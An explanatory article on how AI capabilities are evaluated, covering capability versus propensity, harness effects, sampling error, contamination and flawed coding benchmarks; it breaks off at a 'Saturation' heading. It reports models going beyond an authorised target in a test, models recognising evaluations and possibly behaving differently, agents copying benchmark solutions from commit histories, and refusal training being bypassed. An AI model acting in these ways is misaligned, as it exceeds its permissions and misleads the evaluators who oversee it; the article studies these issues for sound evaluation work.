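# Capability Evaluation of AI Models: Planned, Emergent and Dangerous Capabilities

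## Capability evaluation and the labels planned, emergent and dangerous

Capability evaluation is the attempt to find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Evaluators give a model questions or tasks, score its output, and infer its abilities from the scores. Developers plan many of these abilities, such as writing computer code. Others emerge without anyone aiming for them, and a few could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Developers use the results to compare models and to decide whether a model is safe to release. Lawmakers have started to rely on such tests too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act refer to benchmarks, the field's standard tests.

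General-purpose AI creates the need for capability evaluation and these labels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A bank's credit-scoring program only estimates whether a borrower will repay, whereas a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 can summarise a contract, describe a photograph and debug a program, and its users keep finding new uses for it.

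### Why nobody can read the abilities off the design

A general-purpose model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a "weight". In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. A language model learns by guessing missing words. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) treat this way of learning, called self-supervision, as perhaps the most distinctive feature of general-purpose models, because the developer trains the network for no particular task beyond this guessing. In post-training, developers refine the result with further examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.

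Training a language model does not involve specifying a list of abilities. A conventional program follows instructions that somebody wrote, and a patient reader can often work out from the code what it will do. The developer of a language model knows the architecture, data, computing power and training objective, but could study all four without learning whether the model can plan a chemical synthesis. During training, the network forms whatever internal representations help it predict text and spreads them over an enormous number of weights. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, and Bengio and colleagues judge current techniques for looking inside a network unreliable. They conclude that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

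How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. In 2025, experimental models solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, while leading models still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A person who can solve those problems can also count objects, but evaluators have to test a model on both tasks.

### The model and the system around it

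Evaluators must first decide whether they are testing a model or a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Some components extend what a model can do. For example, a harness (often called "scaffolding") is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, so that it can work through a long task instead of answering once. Other components limit what the model can do, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests.

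Test results for a model may not hold for the system built around it, and the reverse is also true. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-parking car. Good results for its object-recognition model do not show that the car is safe, because the car must also steer precisely and avoid obstacles. Conversely, a chatbot whose filter blocks every question about explosives may contain a model that could answer them all, and anyone who gets round the filter can use that model.

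A claim that "GPT-5 can do this" is incomplete. Carro and colleagues say an evaluator should also state the name and version of the system, whether anyone has trained it further, how the evaluator accessed it (through the programming interface or a consumer product), the settings, the tools, and the budget of computing or queries. Two evaluators who differ on any of these can correctly report different abilities for the same model.

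### The definition, and how it departs from testing against a specification

Evaluators of task-specific AI avoid most of this trouble. The developer of the credit-scoring program holds back some past loans from the training data, runs the program on them and counts how often it correctly predicts what the borrowers did. Wang and colleagues explain that this method works because the program has one task, so evaluators know what to measure, and because it will only process loan applications, so they know what range of inputs to cover. Anyone with the same data can also repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, since it was trained to predict words and people want it for other things. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, but Wang and colleagues call the connection between these abilities and performance on any real task "quite tenuous".

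Xia and colleagues wrote their definition of capability evaluation for this situation, wanting a vocabulary that AI researchers, software engineers and policymakers could share. They define the term as the comprehensive assessment of a general-purpose model's or system's overall capabilities, "including planned, unplanned, emerging, or dangerous capabilities". They add "beyond functions" in brackets, which is important because a function, in software engineering, is something the product is supposed to do.

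Xia and colleagues define testing as running a model on selected cases, each with an expected outcome. Verification confirms that a product meets its specified requirements, and validation confirms that it serves the uses its users intend. All three require someone to have decided what the product should do, even if they haven't written it down. A tester might check whether translation software renders a contract correctly, while a capability evaluator tries to find out what else the underlying model can do, without a list of answers prepared in advance. Xia and colleagues accordingly leave capability out of the evaluation of narrow AI, which they assess only for accuracy, quality and risk.

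The tools overlap much more than the purposes do. According to Xia and colleagues, evaluators carry out a capability evaluation through benchmarking and testing, so the same set of questions can serve either purpose.

The definition has two weaknesses. First, "comprehensive" sets a standard no one can meet, because people use these models in so many ways that, as Bengio and colleagues observe, it is very difficult to design tests that anticipate every way of failing. In practice, evaluators test for a few abilities that matter to them. Second, the definition explains capability evaluation in terms of capabilities without saying what a capability is. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) makes this criticism of the whole field, where evaluators routinely treat a score as a measurement of capability without ever specifying what the word means. A workable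 definition of a capability is something a model would reliably succeed at, under stated conditions, if someone directed it at the task. This is different from a model's propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to choose.

### Instruments and evaluators

Four instruments do most of the work.

- A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Different models sit the same paper, and evaluators compare the marks.
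- An **agent task** gives the model a goal and some tools, for example a fault to repair in a large piece of software, and leaves it to plan and carry out the steps.
- In **red teaming**, experts play the part of an attacker and probe for harmful behaviour, changing their approach according to what the model does.
- A **human uplift trial** measures people. One group attempts a task with the model's help and a control group attempts it with ordinary resources such as the internet; the difference in their success is the uplift.

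Benchmarks are quick to run but often give an incomplete picture, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among its member AI developers. Red teaming and uplift trials need human experts and much more time, but their evidence applies better outside the laboratory. In principle, developers therefore run the quick tests first and use the slower ones only if a model scores too high for the quick tests to be conclusive. The Forum acknowledges that in practice developers often run the different kinds of evaluation in parallel.

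It is debatable whether uplift trials belong on the list. Carro and colleagues cite the definition by Xia and colleagues but set aside what they call impact evaluations, which measure the effects of deployed systems, usually with human subjects, and treat the AI's assistance as an intervention. This is reasonable if the object of study is the AI system itself, but it is awkward for the gravest risks. If the worry is that a beginner with a chatbot could do what used to take a trained biologist, the test has to include the beginner.

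Developers carry out many of these evaluations themselves and publish results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. They have the best access, since they know what data went into training and what went wrong during it, and they have internal models more capable than any on sale. They also have a commercial interest in the results, which is one reason for others to check them.

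Some governments have set up institutes for this purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026, reprinted by OODA Loop) describes how the institute had to keep making its tests harder. It first asked a chatbot questions, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges (puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text), and now simulates multi-step attacks.

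Independent groups make up the rest. METR, a research organisation, runs agent tasks. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, compiled the public evidence on Anthropic's claims about its model in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Sceptics accused Anthropic of making the model sound more dangerous than it was, whereas the usual suspicion is that developers understate the danger.

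Many groups evaluate AI models, but their results do not form a single overall assessment. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework, criticises existing evaluations of dangerous capabilities for covering only one company's models or one ability, or for reporting separate measurements that cannot be combined into a profile.

### Three questions behind the labels

Xia and colleagues do not define their four adjectives, and elsewhere in the same paper they combine two of them in the phrase "intended and unintended/emergent" capabilities. The slash equates an ability that nobody aimed for with one that nobody could have foreseen. Whether anyone aimed for an ability, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether it is dangerous are separate questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

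An ability is planned if the developer aimed for it and unplanned otherwise. The evidence is what the developer trained the model on and rewarded it for, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

An emergent capability is one that could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller or earlier models. The evidence is those models' scores, and the developer's intentions are irrelevant. A company can spend a year working towards an ability without knowing whether the next model will have it, and an ability that nobody wanted can appear exactly as expected from earlier scores.

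A capability is dangerous if it removes or weakens an obstacle on a credible path to serious harm. The evidence for this comes largely from outside the model. *FUSE* notes that the term "dangerous capability" requires a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm and by what steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the capabilities usually considered dangerous, including cyberattack, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation and deception, and the ability to do AI research or to operate without human control.

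Four examples show how the answers come apart.

| Ability | Did the developer aim for it? | Could anyone have predicted it? | Could it do serious harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Yes | Largely | Seldom by itself |
| Helping with laboratory biology | Yes, for scientists | In part | Yes, if it carries a novice past a hard step towards a weapon |
| Recognising a test | Apparently not | Unclear | Indirectly |
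| Finding security flaws in software | Depends on the model | The trend, yes; the size of the latest jump, perhaps not | Yes |

Code writing is the simplest case. Developers reward models during post-training for code that works, and most code is harmless. The complexity of the software tasks that models can complete has grown steadily enough for researchers to fit a doubling time to it.

In laboratory biology, the label given to an ability can depend on who uses it. Models help researchers form hypotheses and work out why an experiment failed, and developers advertise this. The same help could serve someone trying to grow a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum holds that general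 abilities such as scientific understanding correlate strongly with performance in specialised fields, so general scores give some warning of risky abilities. It also accepts that a model may improve in a narrow, risky field while its general scores stay the same.

Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, though developers have little apparent reason to want this ability. It does no direct harm, but a model that has it could behave differently during tests, and evaluators could then miss dangerous capabilities before release. Whether a model does behave differently depends on its propensities.

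The ability to find security flaws has the most varied record. In November 2026 OpenAI released a model that its announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026), described as "trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities", so the ability is planned for that model. CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, so the ability is also dangerous by the company's judgement. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those vulnerabilities were previously unknown.

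Seven months earlier, Anthropic had limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies because of the same ability, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. Its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, so a planned and mostly harmless ability had led to an unplanned and dangerous one.

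It is harder to say whether that skill was also emergent. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which reports an evaluation done at Anthropic, calls the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks a "step-change" over earlier models. The AI Security Institute also saw a step up, but in a field where performance was already improving fast. Someone who knew the earlier scores could have expected the next model to be better at hacking and still have been surprised by how much better it was.

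Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, the levels at which they call for stronger safeguards, based on the harm an ability could do, whether or not anyone intended or foresaw the ability. A safety rule that applied only to unplanned abilities would have covered Claude Mythos Preview but not GPT-6 Cyber.

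## What it means to say that a model can do something

The working definition of a capability comes from philosophers, who have long analysed human abilities as conditionals: to say that a person can swim is to say that she would swim if she tried. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply this idea to AI. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it tried. The definition is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as trying for a language model, how often the model has to succeed, and which prompts and tools it may use.

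### Why simpler definitions fail

Harding and Sharadin argue that doing X once is not enough to show that a model can do X. They imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every word at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of giving any answer that a language model gives, but nobody would conclude from one lucky correct answer that it can do sums.

Counting successes over many questions solves that problem, but the count still depends on the evaluator's choice of prompt and settings. It measures performance, which is what a model does on a particular occasion. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the difference between performance and ability with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he hasn't lost his skill. Language models are very sensitive to test conditions. A different prompt, or an instruction to reason step by step,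 can raise a model's score considerably while its weights stay the same.

Harding and Sharadin think most machine learning researchers take "a model can do X" to mean that there are some conditions under which it reliably gets X right. They object that even reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin might be sorting the vases by how worn they are, in a test where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but it relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

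Harding and Sharadin therefore put the conditional back in. On their full definition, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X.

### What counts as trying

"Directed at X" means for models roughly what "trying to do X" means for people, without implying that the model has a will. Harding and Sharadin offer a test for it. If a model is adding when it answers "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?". If the prompt begins with an order to output 57 whatever the question, the model answers 23 + 34 correctly but still outputs 57 when 23 becomes 24, so it isn't adding. A model that passes the test but gets its sums wrong counts as having tried to add and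 failed.

The evaluator then discards every output that fails the test for trying and calculates the success rate on the rest. A model that attempts ten questions out of a hundred and gets nine right scores 9% on an ordinary benchmark and 90% under this procedure. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and they want evaluators to set the test for trying in advance. Otherwise an evaluator could excuse any failure by saying that the model hadn't tried.

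The test does not work for every task. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the task, so there is nothing irrelevant to vary. A test of behaviour also cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same outputs. Harding and Sharadin accept both points and say that researchers may sometimes have to look inside the network.

### How reliable, and under which conditions

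Harding and Sharadin set no minimum success rate. They think it depends on the capability, because a single situation in which a model produces hate speech, for example, may be cause for concern. Evaluators sometimes report results at more than one success rate. METR, for instance, gives the length of task a model can complete at 50% success and the length it can complete at 80%.

Models with the same average score can differ in reliability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a hypothetical example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. Another solves nine tasks at least once but none on all four attempts. If the second model succeeds on 24 of its 40 attempts, both score 60%. The first is better for someone who wants to hand over a task without supervising it, but someone who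 can retry will get more tasks solved with the second.

The same gap appears when evaluators vary the wording of a question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separately counts the questions a model answers correctly in at least one phrasing and those it answers correctly in every phrasing. Models got many questions wrong in the original wording but right in another. An ordinary benchmark uses only one phrasing per question, so it understates what a model can sometimes do and overstates what it can do reliably.

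Most evaluators average a model's scores across questions. *Position*, by Jo and Wilson, traces this practice to classical test theory, a statistical model that treats a human exam score as the sum of true ability and random error. Random errors cancel out over enough questions. Jo and Wilson argue that a language model's errors are often systematic because they depend on phrasing, settings and the surrounding conversation, so asking more questions in the same style will not remove them.

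Which conditions to allow depends on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the prompt, the tools, any content filter and the rule that picks a token from the scores. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. If evaluators hold a piece of software fixed in every test, they may as well count it as part of the model.

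It follows that a fair comparison of two models may require different prompts, since the same prompt may suit one and handicap the other. Harding and Sharadin would have the evaluator find the best conditions for each model, provided that the model is trying under those conditions and the prompt doesn't give the answer away.

### Capability and propensity

The conditional also separates capability from propensity. If a model does X only when it tries to, the rate at which it does X is the rate at which it tries (its propensity) multiplied by its success rate when it tries (its capability). A model that tries on 1% of requests and succeeds on 90% of those attempts does X on 0.9% of requests. An evaluator who sees only the 0.9% cannot tell whether the model rarely tries but usually succeeds, or often tries but usually fails.

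*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) gives a harmless example of the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do. It tested whether three models would use solutions that defy ordinary causation, such as supernatural ones, when writing stories or solving problems. They tended not to, but when the researchers asked for such solutions outright, the models produced them in 80–87% of trials. The check was exploratory, with only 30 trials per model, but it is enough to show that inability was not why the models tended to leave these solutions out.

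A propensity score, which measures what a model tends to do, can be mistaken for a capability score, which measures what it can do. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published results from a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is evidence about Astra's tendencies, but not evidence that it would fail to break into an unauthorised target if someone directed it to.

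### A domain of inputs or a function inside the network

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) sketches some other accounts of what a capability is. One ties a capability to a domain of inputs, written *f*|*A* ≈ *g*, meaning that the model *f* behaves approximately like the function *g* on every input in the set *A*. If *g* is addition and *A* is the set of whole numbers below a thousand, the claim is that the model adds such numbers correctly, and it doesn't cover larger ones. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) does something similar in practice, grouping test questions that share the same conditions into "slices" and looking for consistent behaviour within each.

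Another account locates the capability inside the network. A model can add if some circuit in it, meaning a connected part of the network, computes sums, whether or not that circuit is ever active when the model answers a question. (Anwar and colleagues also consider borrowing a method from psychology, where a capability would be a statistical factor that explains why some models score higher than others.)

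The domain and internal accounts disagree about a model that has a circuit for addition but has learned to refuse addition requests. On the domain account, the model lacks the capability over ordinary requests, because its responses don't match addition. On the internal account, it has the capability, because part of the network can still compute sums. The internal account is more useful for safety, because a little further training might reactivate a dormant circuit. But researchers cannot yet find circuits reliably enough to apply this account, and ruling out a capability would require showing that no part of the network computes it. The domain account is easier to test, and it requires evaluators to specify which inputs their claim covers.

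Harding and Sharadin's account falls between the other two. Like the domain account, it uses behaviour as evidence, but it sets refusals aside instead of counting them as failures. That makes it the most useful of the three for evaluators who can question a model but can't inspect its internals.

### Refusals, memorised answers and tools

Developers commonly use post-training to make models refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly reduces how often a model tries a task, not how often it succeeds when it tries. They point out that the training changes the weights relatively little, that modest further training undoes it, and that cleverly written prompts bypass it. Anwar and colleagues conclude that a low benchmark score can mean either that a model lacks a capability or that it has the capability and doesn't use it. Telling these apart requires elicitation,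 which means drawing out a model's best performance.

Perfect refusal training would be a problem for the account. If a model never attempts hate speech, whatever anyone types, it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that the training has removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin concede this and, drawing on the literature on human ability, suggest requiring that some action leading to success is practically available to the model. For a language model, they measure availability by the probability that the model produces the relevant text. This handles the extreme case but again raises the question of how small a probability still counts. A perfect content filter is easier to deal with because it limits the system without changing the model.

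A model that has memorised the answers meets the reliability condition but not the trying condition. Harding and Sharadin cite a study which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect, so its high score on them was poor evidence of causal reasoning. New questions would have been a better test. Harding and Sharadin also note that a model that has memorised every question it will be asked can do the job in that one setting, just as Kevin could earn his living at an auction house that only sold vases he had already seen.

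Tools cause another problem for the definition. A model with a calculator multiplies large numbers correctly, and it passes the test for trying because its answers depend on the numbers and not on the phrasing. The definition requires only some set of background conditions, and the calculator is one of them, so the model counts as able to multiply. By the same reasoning, a model that can only press a button is capable of whatever the button does. Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this when they say that very complex scaffolding creates a new model, but a calculator is too simple for that to apply.

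Prompts raise the same difficulty. Anwar and colleagues describe a model that can add but can't multiply until the prompt explains, with worked examples, how to multiply by repeated addition. They consider it an open question whether the model already had the ability or learned it from the prompt, and suggest that game theory might help to divide the credit between a model and the parts around it. One measure they mention, the Shapley value, averages what each part contributes over every order in which the parts could join. If a model alone solves 20% of problems, a calculator alone solves none, and the two together solve 90%, the model adds 20 points when it comes first and 90 when it comes second. Its average is 55, and the calculator gets the remaining 35. A security official who wants to know what an attacker could do needs the combined 90% rather than this split, because the attacker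 has both parts.

### One success in twenty attempts

A model that succeeds once in twenty attempts has a measured success rate of 5%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 5%, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

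If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, whether it has the capability depends mostly on how easily someone can recognise a success. Fifty attempts yield two or three successes on average. If the task is to find an input that crashes a program, a short script can test all fifty and keep any that work. The model and the script together succeed 92% of the time, so it would be odd to deny that this system can do the task. If the task is to propose a drug molecule, and each check takes months of laboratory work, a chemist can't readily tell which of the fifty proposals are good, and picking one at random gives her only a 5% chance of success. Retrying also doesn't help when the first failure prevents another attempt, for example when a failed break-in alerts the people guarding a network.

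Easy checks help even more when a task has several steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. The model solves the whole problem only about 0.24% of the time (0.3^5) and looks incapable. But if someone can check each step and allow up to ten independent tries at it, the model has a 97% chance of getting through each step and about an 87% chance of finishing all five.

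The 92% figure assumes that attempts are independent, and it applies to a single task. A model might average 5% on a benchmark because it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others. Fifty attempts at each task would then leave the average at 5%. Twenty attempts also give an imprecise estimate of the success rate. After one success in twenty, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is about 6% at the low end of that interval and practically certain at the high end.

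Wang and colleagues call a model incapable of solving a problem if its success rate is below about 2.3%, the highest rate still plausible after 128 attempts without a success. They call it capable if the rate is at least 12.5%, or one expected success in eight attempts. They call anything in between, such as 5%, a transitional state. But these cut-offs reflect a researcher's computing budget. A model with a 2.3% success rate still has about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts, so an attacker who can easily check the results and is willing to keep trying could use it.

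### Whose capability did ARC-AGI-3 measure?

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments, while every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored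 96.7% with the adapter when the model's reasoning effort was set to "none".

On Harding and Sharadin's account, both harnesses are background conditions, and success under one favourable set is enough. Astra can therefore play these games at close to the maximum score, and the Standard harness is like the bad light in Kevin's room. It seems less plausible that the adapter supplies part of the skill, as a calculator would, because it mainly gives Astra access to its own earlier work. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made a similar distinction when OpenAI used such settings in July. He accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use but ruled out harnesses that people had built for the benchmark. With such a harness, much of the skill can belong to the people who wrote it. In an earlier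 test, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 used a hand-crafted harness and scored 97.1% on a game the harness's writers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Still, Astra scored 99.9% with a working memory, and it will play worse for a customer whose software discards its reasoning. It is hard to tell from the score how much worse, because ARC-AGI-3 rewards efficiency as well as success. On each level, the scoring rule divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the model needed and squares the result, up to a maximum of 1. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human would score about 63%, and so might a model that played two-thirds of the levels perfectly and got stuck on the rest.

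The choice of harness matters most when people compare models. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. Harding and Sharadin's rule of giving each model its best conditions would compare Astra's 99.9% with the 38.3% that OpenAI reported for Sol with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. Astra leads by 55 points when both models use the Standard harness and by 62 when each has its best conditions.

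## Planned capabilities and how benchmarks measure them

Planned capabilities are the easiest to measure because a developer that trains a model to write code already knows what to test. Developers usually test these capabilities with a benchmark and report the score as a percentage. People then infer an ability from the score, for example that a model with 80% on a coding benchmark is "good at software engineering". That conclusion depends on several inferences from the benchmark's tasks, any of which can be wrong.

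Carro and colleagues distinguish the capability under test from the task, the criterion (what makes an answer good) and the metric (which turns the criterion into a number). In SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, the capability is software engineering and the task is to repair a fault in an existing program. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the problems come from 12 open-source Python projects, where users had reported faults and programmers had since fixed them. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then tries to write its own fix.

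The criterion is that the change repairs the fault and breaks nothing else. The metric is a set of automatic tests that the model can't see. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, and others check that the rest of the program still works. The model earns the point only if every test passes. Carro and colleagues warn that evaluators who confuse the criterion with the metric can no longer ask whether the metric is any good. For example, a change can repair the fault and still fail the tests. All-or-nothing marking also gives no credit for a nearly correct repair, which can make gradual improvement look sudden.

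### Sampling error

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks. A different 100 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 100, that is √(0.24/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it is 60% plus or minus about 10 points.

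Halving this error takes four times as many tasks, because *n* is under a square root. A score of 60% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 4 points. The same score on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, has a margin of about 18 points. Running the model ten times on those 30 problems averages out the model's randomness, but it doesn't make the problems more representative of mathematics.

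The error matters most when people rank models. If model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 67, their intervals overlap widely. Since both models attempted the same tasks, an evaluator can look at the tasks on which they differ. If B solved everything that A solved and seven tasks more, its lead is unlikely to be luck, because seven differences between equally able models would all favour the same one only about 1.6% of the time (2 × 0.5^7). If B solved 27 tasks that A missed, and A solved 20 that B missed, the overall scores would be the same, but B's lead could easily be chance.

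A small sampling error does not make a score meaningful. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that human experts had checked, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The rise is a little over two standard errors, so chance alone is not a good explanation. But OpenAI concluded that such gains no longer reflected meaningful improvement at real software development.

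### Tasks that do not represent the ability

A benchmark can measure its own tasks accurately and still mislead people about the ability it is named after. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that by 2018 language models beat people on a reading comprehension benchmark, though they were still useless for most tasks.

The mix of tasks in a benchmark can affect the score as much as the model does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents complete pieces of its research work on their own. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that runs finished models. A benchmark called "AI research" could correctly give these agents a score of about 68% if it had four monitoring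 tasks for every task of writing such code, or about 36% if the proportions were reversed.

Benchmark makers also have a reason to favor tasks such as programs and sums, which a computer can mark far more easily than a research proposal. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists features of real work that benchmarks tend to omit as a result. Tasks at work often depend on other tasks and people, the goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the job was done well. A benchmark of self-contained, easily checked problems is therefore likely to overstate how well a model does at a whole job.

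### Training on the answers

Contamination means that a model was trained on the test problems or their solutions. Some overlap is hard to avoid with SWE-bench, because many developers train their models on the public projects that its problems come from.

OpenAI noticed the problem when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a detail from the public release notes, that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. A programmer working only from the description would not have known this.

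OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about every problem in the benchmark, with up to 15 rounds of varied prompts for each. All three could reproduce some of the original human fixes or details of the problem text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change along with the programmer's comment above it, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced a description and a fix from only the task's ID number.

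This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised their scores. A model that can recite a fix might also have found it without having seen it. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but doesn't estimate how many points this added.

One remedy is to keep the problems private. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes FrontierMath, a benchmark for which expert mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. The rules also require that a guess have no more than a 1% chance of being right, so most answers are large, unobvious numbers.

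Even a model that has never seen the answers may find them during the test. SWE-bench Pro is a later benchmark with longer and more realistic coding tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped it from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes.

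### Faulty tasks

Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems for SWE-bench Verified to remove bad ones, and 500 were kept. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests so strict that they rejected correct solutions. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a correct fix failed if it called the function anything else. Another 18.8% had tests for behavior the description did not mention. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical routine, but the tests also checked fixes for two others.

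The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI had picked because they were giving trouble. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A perfectly skilled model with no inside knowledge might therefore score only about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. Further gains could come largely from knowing what the tests required.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of all the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its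 recommendation. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken task that the filter didn't flag.

These faults push scores in both directions, so subtracting 30% from a published score would not correct it. Overly strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions unfairly lower a model's score, while tests that check too little raise it by accepting unfinished repairs.

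The leading model's score of 80.3% is suspiciously high. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 72.6%, so the leading model must have passed some broken ones. Weak tests do not fully explain this, since the agents' review found them in only 4.1% of tasks. The engineers' count leaves a similar gap, since they judged 65.9% of tasks sound and found weak tests to be the main fault in another 9.4%. Either the model guessed or already knew some requirements that the descriptions left out, or the reviewers marked some hard but fair tasks as broken.

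A benchmark can contain errors even if its problems are kept private. If the stored answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly loses the point, so a low score may reflect errors in the answer key more than the model's ability.

### Saturation

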